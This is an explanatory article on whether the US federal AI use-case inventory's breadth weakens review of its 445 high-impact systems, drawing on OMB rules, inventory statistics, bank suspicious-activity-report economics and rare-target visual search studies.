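# Does broad AI registration dilute scrutiny of the few high-risk systems?

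## What is an AI register, and who reviews it?

An AI register is an official list where organisations must record the AI systems they run or what they use them for. Governments use registers to tell the public where officials rely on AI, to let agencies learn from each other's projects, and to find the uses that need checking. The US federal government's register, called the AI use case inventory, held 3,611 entries for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that agencies marked 445 of them as high-impact, the label for uses with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Many of the others are routine back-office tools whose failure would not seriously harm anyone.

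Some fear that broad registration draws the few people able to examine AI away from the few systems that could do real damage. "Dilution" here means a fall in the scrutiny of high-risk systems caused by registering low-risk ones.

### What an entry holds

Each entry in the inventory describes one use case, a specific purpose for which an agency uses AI or plans to. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, designs the form. The version in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has 23 fields that can apply to any use case, including its name, its stage of development, the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, the vendor, the training data and any personal information involved. In one multiple-choice field, the agency reports whether the use is high-impact. If it answers yes and the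 system is fully deployed, it fills in nine more fields about risk. Because each entry covers a purpose, many entries can involve the same commercial model, and no field covers what that model could do if used for a different task.

People often use "registration" for three different jobs. Listing means filling in the form, classifying means deciding which label the use deserves, and reviewing means examining the system. A review counts as scrutiny only if the examiner can demand changes or stop the use. An agency can list its systems well but hardly review them.

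A case from September 2026 shows that a system can be reviewed without being listed or labelled high-impact. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) had drawn attention to a pilot programme for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had not listed the pilot in its inventory, and its managers thought the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and had found the pilot without using the inventory.

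### How the duty grew

President Trump created the inventory in December 2020 with Executive Order 13960 (Federal Register, 2020). Each agency had to list its non-classified and non-sensitive uses of AI every year, including planned ones. As part of the inventory, agencies also had to review the AI they already had in operation against the order's principles, which include lawfulness, accuracy and security. Within 120 days of finishing the list, they had to plan either to bring each application into line with the order or to retire it. The order excluded AI inside common commercial products, such as word processors and map navigation. So the original design combined a fairly narrow list with a review of every listed system in operation, although agencies had to carry out their plans only "subject to existing resource levels". Agencies began publishing inventories in June 2022, according to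 Digital Government Hub's *2024 Federal Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases*.

Congress wrote the inventory requirement into statute in December 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act, whose text appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 40—Public Buildings, Property, and Works*. The Act requires agencies to prepare an inventory, share it with one another and publish it. The inventory section doesn't require anyone to review what is listed. It exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and it runs for five years, so the statutory duty lapses around the beginning of 2028 unless Congress renews it. The executive order has no end date.

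President Biden brought review back in a different form. In an October 2023 executive order, he told OMB to write minimum safeguards for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. OMB issued them in March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memo that used two labels. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, explain that "safety-impacting" covered significant effects on human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets, while "rights-impacting" covered civil rights, privacy, equal opportunity and access to services. Uses with neither label went on the list but did not require the safeguards.

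President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. On April 3 OMB replaced the memo with Memorandum M-25-21, which merges the two labels into one, "high-impact". Friedler and Selbst find more continuity than change. They argue that the range of covered AI stayed much the same, although OMB dropped election integrity and a group of education uses from the list of purposes presumed to be high-impact. Friedler worked on the Biden memo, so she has some stake in its survival, but the two texts support their reading. An important change is that the label now depends on whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision, which sounds harder to meet than the earlier test, noted by Brookings, of whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome.

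The duty still stands in late 2026 under a new name. Following an executive order of September 29, 2026, the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory* uses "super intelligence" where earlier inventories used "AI".

### What the high-impact label sets off

OMB defines high-impact AI as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" of a certain weight. The effect must be legal, material, binding or otherwise significant, and it must fall on at least one of six things:

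- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including classified information

A use can meet the definition even with a human in the loop. OMB also wrote "a" principal basis, which on a plain reading can include an output that an official weighs alongside other factors.

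To save agencies from arguing every case afresh, OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for action in any of fifteen areas:

1. safety-critical functions of infrastructure, government facilities, emergency services, food safety and traffic control
2. movements of robots, vehicles or industrial equipment that could seriously injure people
3. attack or active defence that could cause significant injury
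4. transport, safety, design, development or use of hazardous chemicals or biological agents
5. design, construction or testing of equipment and public infrastructure whose failure would endanger people
6. medical devices, diagnosis and treatment, the allocation of care under public insurance, and control of health-insurance costs
7. access to government facilities and their security
8. sanctions, trade restrictions and export controls
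9. removing protected speech or limiting its reach
10. law enforcement uses such as identifying suspects, forecasting crime, monitoring social media and informing sentencing or parole
11. risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek entry or asylum
12. picking individuals out of a crowd by biometrics in public spaces
13. applications for federal benefits, loans and services, including the detection of fraud
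14. federal hiring, pay, promotion, discipline and dismissal
15. translation, where the answer is legally binding or directly informs an agency decision

An official can rebut the presumption by sending the agency's chief AI officer a written explanation, and the agency must publish a summary of it. The principal-basis test gives agencies room to do this, because OMB says in a footnote that AI may be used in a decision process in one of these areas without its output being a principal basis for anything. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the federal personnel agency used similar reasoning to place some hiring tools outside the label. The areas are also defined by what the AI is used for, so an agency that buys a very capable general model to draft letters has no reason to apply the label.

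Once a use has the label, the agency owes it seven minimum practices:

- testing before deployment
- a written impact assessment
- monitoring after launch
- training for the people who operate the system
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- human review and appeal for people whom a decision harms
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document all this. If a use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

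There are two exceptions to the required practices. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and tracks them centrally, people can opt out where possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer may also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate that decision. The agency must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

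Being on the list does not by itself subject a use case to any of this. Under the memo, an agency need only complete a form for a transcription tool or an unlabelled investigative tool. OMB intended the difference. In the overview of *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), it asks for risk management "proportionate to the anticipated risk from its intended use". The 2020 order's broader review of running systems is still formally required, and OMB still cites that order as authority for the inventory, but its 2025 reporting form has no field for such a review. In practice, then, scrutiny depends on the label, and the agency that wants to use the system decides whether to apply it.

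### Who looks at the entries, and with what power

The agency's own chief AI officer has the strongest powers. This official maintains the inventory, sets up the labelling process, oversees compliance, grants waivers, and may at any time overrule a colleague's decision that a use is not high-impact. The job also includes promoting AI. A White House fact sheet of April 2025, quoted by MeriTalk, described the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". Combining these roles matters for dilution because any time the officer's staff spend on the inventory leaves less for their other duties.

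The independent reviewer has the narrower task of reading the impact assessment for each high-impact use and pointing out gaps. The reviewer works inside the agency but took no part in development. The comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk. That official must see them but may sign anyway, so the reviewer can expose a project's weaknesses but cannot stop it.

OMB collects the inventories and checks them against the required fields. It can ask to see any decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, and any evidence that an agency has followed the minimum practices. The memo does not require OMB to approve a particular use before it starts.

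Auditors outside the executive's chain of command can investigate and recommend changes. In a December 2023 review, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, compared the inventories of 23 civilian agencies with the official requirements. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including OMB, and told 15 to correct or complete their inventories. Inspectors general have similar powers within single agencies. At the SBA, FedScoop reported, management accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to build a better process for identifying high-impact uses. The inspector general will close them when management produces evidence. Congress can go further because it writes the law and controls spending, but it rarely deals with individual entries. In May 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would require the SBA to report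 on its AI use every year.

Journalists and researchers may be the inventory's most attentive readers, though they have no formal power. FedScoop reporters noticed that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-recognition service, was in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 list. The Brookings researchers matched entries from one year to the next to see which had lost a risk label. This work depends on a full list, and it can lead to scrutiny in the strict sense only if someone with authority acts on the findings.

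### How a long list could weaken review

The worry is that a broad register leaves experts too little time for the reviews that justified it. An agency has only a handful of people who understand machine learning well enough to question a vendor's test results, and it is not hiring many more. Brookings counted only 160 federal listings since the start of 2025 for full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise. For every entry, however trivial, these experts must find the system's owner, get the form completed and settle the label. Entries multiply as vendors build AI into ordinary software, and the number of experts does not keep up. Inventory deadlines are public, and outsiders notice when an agency misses one, as when the SBA was two months late in 2026. A careless test of a model that scores people for risk may come to light only after it has hurt someone, or never. A sensible official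 under pressure will therefore finish the inventory first.

OMB came close to conceding part of this in 2025, when it called individual reporting of all commercial AI "impracticable" and let agencies certify common office uses as a group, while still telling them to "err on the side of inclusion" when in doubt about the rest. But OMB was objecting to the work of reporting. It did not claim that reviews of dangerous systems had suffered, which is the claim that needs evidence. High-risk systems can escape examination for reasons unrelated to the register's length. The problem with the SBA's fraud pilot, for example, was a missing entry, which a shorter register would not have fixed.

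If long lists do weaken scrutiny, they could do it by three routes, each of which would leave different traces.

**Registration could use up reviewers' hours.** This can happen only if the same people list and review the systems. That is plausible in the United States, where the chief AI officer has both roles, though an agency can leave the forms to its programme offices and keep its experts for the serious cases. If it were happening, reviews would happen later, less often or less thoroughly as entries rose and staff numbers stayed flat.

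**Important entries are overlooked.** Anyone can filter the inventory by its high-impact column, which cuts it from 3,611 rows to 445, so its length hides little if the labels are right. High-risk systems that an agency has wrongly labelled low-risk are easier to miss, because they sit among more than 3,000 other rows not marked high-impact, most of which give a reader no reason to stop. Evidence of this would be harmful systems that had been on the list all along without anyone asking about them.

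**Record-keeping can replace examination** even when nobody is short of time. Seven of the nine extra fields for deployed high-impact uses are multiple choice. One field records whether an independent review has taken place, but none records what the reviewer found. An agency could fill in every field with very little evidence to support its answers. It is less clear that including mundane tools causes this problem, because the same form could be just as uninformative on a list of ten systems. However, a list of thousands does push whoever compiles it towards answers that can be counted in a spreadsheet. To detect the problem, an auditor would have to request the test results and the reviewer's comments and compare them with the agency's answers.

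## When does a longer register mean less scrutiny?

Whether a longer register reduces scrutiny of high-risk systems depends mostly on how reviewers divide their time. Suppose the government's reviewers have 10,000 hours a year in total to examine AI. That figure is invented, as are the screening times and error rates that follow. The register in this example has the US inventory's 3,611 entries, and the inventory's 445 high-impact uses stand in for the systems that are actually high-risk.

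### Dividing 10,000 hours

If reviewers split their time equally, each entry gets 2.8 hours. If agencies then add another 3,611 mundane tools, each entry gets 1.4 hours, so the high-risk systems get half as much scrutiny as before. This is the clearest case of dilution, but few offices would divide their time equally.

A more sensible office would triage entries first. Suppose a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each entry and sorts it correctly every time. Screening takes 903 hours, which leaves 20.4 hours for each high-risk system. Doubling the list with mundane tools doubles the screening time, but each high-risk system still gets 18.4 hours. The list would have to grow about sixfold before the time for each high-risk system fell by half.

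Real screeners make mistakes. Suppose they catch 90% of the high-risk entries and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. On the original list, they flag about 400 high-risk systems and 160 mundane tools, and each flagged entry gets 16.3 hours of review. On the doubled list, they flag the same 400 and about 340 mundane tools, so each gets only 11.1 hours. Most of that drop comes from the extra false alarms, which each take up a full review, rather than from the extra screening time.

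| | 3,611 entries | 7,222 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split: hours per entry | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Perfect screen: hours per high-risk system | 20.4 | 18.4 |
| Imperfect screen: hours per flagged entry | 16.3 | 11.1 |
| Imperfect screen: share of flags that are right | 72% | 54% |
| Imperfect screen: high-risk systems missed | about 45 | about 45 |

The number of misses stays at about 45 because it depends on how well the screeners recognise a high-risk system, and the example holds that fixed.

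Average hours can understate the damage, because a review that is too short may be worthless. Suppose a useful review takes 15 hours. Reviewers could examine every entry they flag on the original list with time left over, but they could finish only about 546 of the 739 flagged on the doubled list. If they took the flagged entries in random order, about 100 high-risk systems that the screen correctly flagged would get no review.

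When dangerous systems are very rare, a more precise screening question would help far more than a shorter list. Suppose only 5 of the 3,611 entries are dangerous. The same screen would catch four or five of them and wrongly flag about 180 others, so only about 2% of flags would be right. Reviewers would have plenty of time, about 49 hours per flagged entry, but would work through 40 false alarms for every real case. If the screeners' errors are independent, there is also a 41% chance that they would miss at least one of the five. Cutting the list in half would raise the share of correct flags only to about 5%. To make half the flags correct on the full list, the screeners would have to wrongly flag no more than about one mundane tool in 800.

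### Crying wolf

In the example, the extra entries arrive for no particular reason. In practice, people who file reports respond to rewards and penalties, and economists have studied this most closely in banking. US banks must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, when they suspect that a customer is laundering money. Investigators use these reports to choose whom to investigate. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built a formal model of how the system can fail when banks file too much. It has one bank, one government and one transaction:

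1. The transaction is money laundering with probability α, which is less than one half.
2. The bank can pay a cost m to monitor the transaction. If it does, it gets a signal, high or low, that is right with probability δ.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which costs it c. The report is too short to convey how suspicious the bank is, so the government learns only whether the bank filed.
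4. The government decides how hard to investigate. Its chance of uncovering the truth is I₁ if the bank filed and I₀ if it did not.
5. If investigators prove laundering that the bank did not report, the government fines the bank F. There is no penalty for reporting an innocent customer.

When a bank gets a low signal, the transaction is probably innocent, but the chance of laundering isn't zero. By Bayes' rule, that chance is β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α + δ − 2αδ). Staying silent costs the bank β₀ × I₀ × F on average, while filing costs c, so the bank files even on a transaction that looks innocent once F is greater than c / (β₀ × I₀).

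Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. A high signal then raises the chance of laundering to 8.3%, and a low signal reduces it to 0.11%. If a report costs $100 to file and investigators uncover one in ten unreported cases, the bank does better to report everything once the fine exceeds about $890,000. The government then learns nothing from a report, because the chance that a reported transaction is laundering is the same 1% as for any transaction. In practice regulators fine banks for weak procedures and not for one missed transaction, but the fines can be large, such as the $50 million AmSouth Bank paid.

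A very low fine also fails, because the bank saves money by not monitoring at all. As fines rise from zero, prosecutions therefore increase at first and then fall back to where they started. The published version of the paper, Takáts (2011), summarizes the result as "more reports can mean less information." The country ends up worse off than with no fines, because the bank now pays to monitor and report without giving investigators any useful information.

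Takáts's evidence is American data from 1996 to 2004. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN warned that banks were filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

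The decline fits the model, but it is weak evidence that over-reporting was the cause. Nobody knows how much laundering took place, and prosecutors may have turned to other crimes after September 2001. Takáts also counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, which leaves out drug cases that began with a bank report. He called the evidence scattered and offered his remedies as suggestions for debate.

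His first remedy is to lower the fines, or to suspend them for a period for banks with a good reporting record. He also proposes charging banks a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. A bank that files a needless report makes every other report a little less informative, and the fee would make it pay for harm it otherwise doesn't bear. He finds that the fine should be lower when laundering is more harmful, because the government then investigates harder and is already more likely to catch a bank that fails to report.

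### A test on Italian data

Italy provides a closer test. In 2009, to reduce needless reports, it moved from fixed reporting criteria towards having banks judge the risk of each transaction themselves. In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) tested whether this worked by combining data on Italian provinces from 2009 to 2012 with national figures from the financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports.

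Reports grew faster than banking activity, and the unit fell behind. The researchers estimate that it left about 8% of reports unanalysed in 2008, 28% in 2010 and 37% in 2011. It dismissed 7.5% of the reports it analysed in 2008 and 20.7% in 2009. By 2012 the unanalysed share had fallen back to about 8% and the dismissed share to 5.4%. The researchers attribute the improvement to a new computer system for handling reports and an increase in staff from 97 to 121.

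This is a useful record of what happens to a review office when filings surge. For two or three years, filings came in faster than staff could review them, and many reports waited. The office then caught up without the volume of reports returning to its old level, so any dilution of scrutiny was temporary.

The study is less convincing about why banks filed more reports. The researchers believe that banks began to require less evidence before reporting, because regulators severely punish failures to report and don't punish over-reporting. But they measured the banks' standard of evidence by the number of reports per recorded crime, so it falls automatically when reports rise. Their text also describes a negative link between this standard and laundering, while their regression table shows a positive one. They had no data on laundering that banks failed to report, and inferred from their model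 that these failures had declined. They also cite an earlier Italian study (Gara and colleagues, 2019), which found that the quality of reports had improved as their number grew.

### What US banks file now

American banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Ten large filers accounted for about 45% of the reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025).

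Banks also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports in fiscal 2025. A bank must file one whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not anything looks wrong. The Treasury set that threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculated that adjusting it would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023 and cut the number of reports by at least 90% every year since 2014. A list can grow much longer under an unchanged rule while the activity it records becomes more ordinary.

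In a June 2026 letter, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) cited GAO's finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of these cash reports. FinCEN reports that in two-thirds of the investigations opened by Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigators in fiscal 2025, the main subject appeared in at least one cash report, but only about 1% of the investigations began with one. Investigators mostly use the reports to look up people they already suspect. A small fraction of the reports can cover most suspects, so the share left unopened is a poor way to judge a list that people use for reference. However, a cash report about a suspect may have added nothing to the case, and FinCEN has an interest in showing that its data are useful.

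Suspicious activity reports start more cases, but still few. About 12% of the IRS investigations opened that year began with any bank-secrecy filing, and nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that the reports have lost value four years in a row. But a fall in the share of investigations that begin with a report could also mean that investigators were getting more leads from elsewhere.

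US officials have nevertheless accepted much of the crying-wolf argument. When regulators issued guidance in October 2025, a Treasury official complained in the press release from FinCEN (2025) about "overwhelming the system with noise." FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), published jointly with the bank regulators, states that banks need not report a transaction merely because it falls near the $10,000 threshold, conduct a separate review of a customer after each report, or document why they decided not to file. In Takáts's model, the last point makes it less burdensome not to file, which should reduce defensive reporting.

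In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) went further, proposing that once a bank has a proper compliance programme, its regulator could take certain enforcement actions only over the most serious failures. This is close to Takáts's idea of lower fines. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, and the October issue of Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still describes both as proposals. Penalties remain heavy. In August FinCEN fined a UBS subsidiary $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer for breaking bank-secrecy law.

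The April proposal left the reporting thresholds unchanged, which disappointed the committee. A Senate bill introduced in October 2025 is meant to simplify bank reporting (Financial Services Perspectives, 2025). FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July 2026 that officials might raise the thresholds (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). Until regulators cut the number of reports, nobody can check whether investigators do better with fewer.

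An AI register resembles the cash reports more than the suspicious activity reports. An agency lists a transcription tool because a rule requires it, and nobody takes the entry as a warning. The high-impact label is closer to a bank's suspicion, but agencies, unlike banks, have an incentive to under-report. Labelling a use obliges the agency to carry out the seven minimum practices, and OMB's memo sets no fine for leaving the label off. Takáts's reasoning therefore implies that agencies will label too few systems, not too many. An inventory entry also contains much more information than the yes-or-no report in his model, so reviewers have a better chance of telling good warnings from bad.

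### The case for more reports

Some analysts want more reports even though most are useless individually. In *More is Better*, Steiner (2010), a former CIA officer, defended a programme that collects police reports of behaviour that might precede a terrorist attack, which are also called suspicious activity reports but are unrelated to banks. Civil-liberties groups had argued that the programme would overwhelm investigators with data about innocent people. Steiner replied that analysts need very many reports to learn what normal looks like.

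He imagines 100 factories, one of which terrorists plan to attack. Over nine years, police have collected 90,000 reports of suspicious behaviour near the factories, about 100 per factory per year. Perhaps four or five of these reports record real surveillance by the attackers. Analysts are unlikely to identify them by reading the reports one at a time. But with enough data, they can estimate how many reports of each kind to expect at each factory and look for a factory that departs from its usual pattern.

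Five extra reports are too few to stand out. If a factory averages 100 reports a year and they arrive independently, the total will commonly vary by about ten in either direction by chance. More years of data would give a better estimate of the average but would not make those swings smaller. The method could still work if the surveillance produced an unusual type of report, such as several people asking about the same gate. Spotting such a pattern would require detailed and consistent records. Steiner admits that with more than 18,000 law enforcement bodies collecting reports, the practical problems might be impossible to overcome in the near term. He proposes a trial and accepts that it would be reasonable to limit the programme if the models couldn't detect simulated attack planning.

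His argument may suit an AI register better than it suits his own example. A reviewer with a complete list can see that one agency has labelled none of its benefits systems high-impact while similar agencies have labelled many. This comparison takes little time, but it requires the unlabelled entries too, so removing entries that look mundane could make it impossible. It can't reveal a system that the agency never listed, and it works badly if agencies describe the same kind of tool in very different ways.

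### Missing what is rare

Experiments on visual search suggest that screeners may become less accurate as the list grows, although the discussion so far has assumed that their accuracy stays the same. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a task designed to resemble checking luggage. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

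In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that people were seeing the tools but pressing the "absent" key out of habit. When they let volunteers correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. In *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) repeated the test with harder images that looked more like real luggage, and people still missed many rare targets. Habitual keypresses seem to explain the errors in easy searches but not in difficult ones.

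*Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) examined why people miss rare targets. It found that when targets were rare, people remained about as able to tell them from harmless objects, but demanded more evidence before reporting one. Several attempts to correct this failed, though a short burst of practice with common targets and immediate feedback worked.

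Experts make similar errors. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers.

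None of these experiments involved reading files, and some of the effect probably doesn't carry over to reviewing a register. A reviewer seldom has to answer within seconds, and can reread an entry, search for a word or ask the agency a question. A greater reluctance to raise the alarm is more likely to carry over, because it concerns judgement rather than eyesight. Someone who has just cleared 200 harmless chatbots may well need more persuading to flag the next entry. Reviewers also seldom find out that they were wrong, so they lack the quick feedback that helped Wolfe's volunteers.

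High-impact uses make up 12% of the US inventory, which is close to the middle condition in the 2005 experiment. Doubling the list with mundane tools would cut that share to 6%. Five dangerous systems in 3,611 would be about 0.14%, far rarer than anything the volunteers faced. If a longer list lowered the screeners' catch rate from 90% to 80%, the misses in the worked example would double from about 45 to 89. That would do more harm than the loss of a few hours per review. But the effect depends on the mix of entries each reviewer reads. Filtering out the obvious office tools first can keep high-risk systems fairly common among the remaining entries.

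### Conditions for dilution

Adding mundane tools to a register should reduce the scrutiny of high-risk systems when most of the following hold:

- The people who review systems also process the entries, and their number doesn't grow with the list.
- Reviewers have no cheap and accurate way to sort entries. In the worked example, an added mundane tool costs about an hour on average: 15 minutes of screening, plus a 5% chance of a 16-hour review that it didn't need. A reliable field on the form would reduce this almost to nothing.
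- Reviews are already near the shortest useful length, so that losing a few hours makes some of them worthless or leaves systems in a queue.
- Filers face penalties for leaving something out but none for raising a false alarm, and reviewers can't tell strong warnings from weak ones.
- High-risk systems are very rare among the entries a reviewer reads, and the reviewer seldom learns of a miss.

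## What fills the US federal inventory?

Science is the largest category in the 2025 inventory, with 758 entries, followed by administration (424), information technology (394), law enforcement (285) and health (272), according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a breakdown of OMB's published data file. Back-office work (administration, IT, and procurement and finance) accounts for 908 entries, a quarter of the total. Its real share is probably higher, because 746 entries fall under none of the breakdown's twelve topics. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies often left the topic blank.

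A science entry can be as harmless as an email sorter. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a Commerce Department tool in the 2022 inventory that counted seabirds and seals in drone photographs.

Most entries describe AI that agencies have not yet put into regular use. Of the 3,273 entries with a recorded stage, 1,479 are in development or purchase, 440 are pilots, 1,040 are deployed and 314 are retired. Brookings puts the share in pilot or pre-deployment at nearly 60%. Reviewers can skip the retired entries, which are there because OMB makes agencies list a system for one more year after they stop using it. Planned systems may deserve more attention, because an agency can usually fix or drop a system more cheaply before launch.

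### Where the high-impact uses are

Agencies review their own systems, so the mix of entries within each agency matters more for dilution than the government-wide total. The table compares the six agencies with the most entries in 2025, using 2024 figures from OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024). The 2024 figures use the older labels "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting".

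| Agency | Entries, 2024 | Entries, 2025 | With a risk label, 2024 | High-impact, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 447 | 4 | 2 |
| NASA | 18 | 425 | 0 | 1 |
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 367 | 145 | 215 |
| Energy | 79 | 340 | 3 | 29 |
| Justice | 240 | 314 | 124 | 114 |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 238 | 34 | 55 |
| All agencies | 2,133 | 3,611 | 351 | 445 |

Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security have 86% of the high-impact uses. At Veterans Affairs, 59% of entries are high-impact, and removing the rest would shorten the department's list by only 152 entries. Health and Human Services and NASA together list three high-impact uses and 869 other entries. If dangerous systems are overlooked in long lists anywhere, it is most likely at these two agencies, provided that some of the 869 should have been labeled high-impact.

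NASA's long inventory may also have created extra work. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had completed impact assessments for all of its use cases, although OMB requires them only for high-impact uses. NASA therefore assessed many low-risk systems, but she did not say how long this took or whether it delayed anything more important. The agency had initially flagged three uses as potentially high-impact, then decided after closer study that they did not meet the criteria.

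### Two totals for 2024

Published growth rates for 2025 range from 69% to 105% because OMB's 2024 total changed after its first release. On December 17, 2024, the day after the filing deadline, OMB listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies, 227 with a risk label. By January 23, 2025, it listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, 351 with one. Four agencies that filed late account for all the added uses: Justice (240), Transportation (66), Education (54) and the National Credit Union Administration (16).

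GovExec reported a 105% increase in 2025 by comparing it with the lower figure, which left out late filings. Brookings used the higher figure, which included them, and found a 69% increase. The Brookings estimate is better because it doesn't count late filings as growth. The late filings also meant that OMB's first consolidated list lacked more than a third of the uses with a risk label. All 124 of the missing labelled uses were from the Justice Department, so mundane entries from other agencies did not cause the gap.

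Sources also disagree on how many agencies took part in 2025. Brookings and AI Analytics count 41. GovExec counts 56 "submitting agencies", as does ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. The counts probably differ because some agencies submitted paperwork but had no individual entries. For example, the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists only common commercial products, which OMB lets agencies report separately.

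### Growth in use and growth in reporting

The growth rate also depends on the starting year. GAO found 1,241 uses at 20 agencies in fiscal 2022, including 353 that agencies did not disclose to the public. The consolidated public list for 2023 had a little over 700. The 2025 total is about three times the 2022 figure and five times the 2023 one, but these counts aren't directly comparable because GAO included undisclosed uses and the lists differed in what they covered. For example, NASA had 375 public uses by GAO's count but 33 in the 2023 list, according to FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are ‘not fully comprehensive and accurate,’ GAO reports*.

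NASA's inventory then fell to 18 entries in 2024 and jumped to 425 in 2025. The agency's spokeswoman said that neither its strategy nor its actual use of AI had changed much. NASA had begun to include previously omitted research and development uses, after changes in the reporting requirements and feedback on its 2024 submission. The 407 additional entries therefore did not represent 407 new systems for its reviewers.

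This change accounts for 28% of the inventory's increase of 1,478 entries between 2024 and 2025. Without NASA in either year, the inventory grew by 51% instead of 69%. The Energy Department's entries rose from 79 to 340. The department attributed an earlier jump, in 2023, to clearer rules on research. If the latest rise has the same cause, it makes sense to exclude the department too, which leaves growth of about 40% across the remaining agencies. Some of that growth also reflects better reporting, since nine agencies reported uses for the first time in 2025.

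NASA also accounts for about a third of the apparent fall in the share of high-impact uses, from 16.5% of entries under the earlier labels to 12.3%. Without NASA in either year, the share fell from 16.6% to 13.9%. The number of labelled uses rose by 94, and Veterans Affairs alone added 70. The share fell because mundane and research entries grew faster.

Actual use of AI also grew. Agencies recorded 228 uses in production in fiscal 2022 and 1,040 deployed uses in 2025, though several hundred entries in each year had no clear stage. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that total entries from 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose from 32 to 282, accounting for almost half of the increase. This fits the spread of chatbots over those years.

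The number of entries is a poor measure of how widely officials use AI. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. Such a deployment can be a single entry, while a research centre with many small models may have dozens. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the increase in entries probably came from both more use and better reporting, as well as from NASA.

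### How the rules move the totals

Research has caused the inventory's largest swings. OMB's original rules excluded it, yet GAO found that nine agencies had listed 277 research uses in 2022. Some did so by mistake, but State Department officials said they had included research projects because they expected them to go into use later.

OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) clarified the exclusion for research and development. It defined the term broadly, to include both the pursuit of knowledge and work to "devise new applications using available knowledge." Agencies had to list such work only if it already influenced decisions about individuals or had an approved path into operations. Officials at Energy and NASA told GAO that this clarification reduced their inventory totals.

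The 2025 guidance excludes only basic and applied research. Agencies must now list research whose purpose is to develop a particular AI application for their own use. This adds more unfinished projects to the inventory, few of which can hurt anyone yet, but it also gives reviewers earlier notice of systems that an agency may later deploy.

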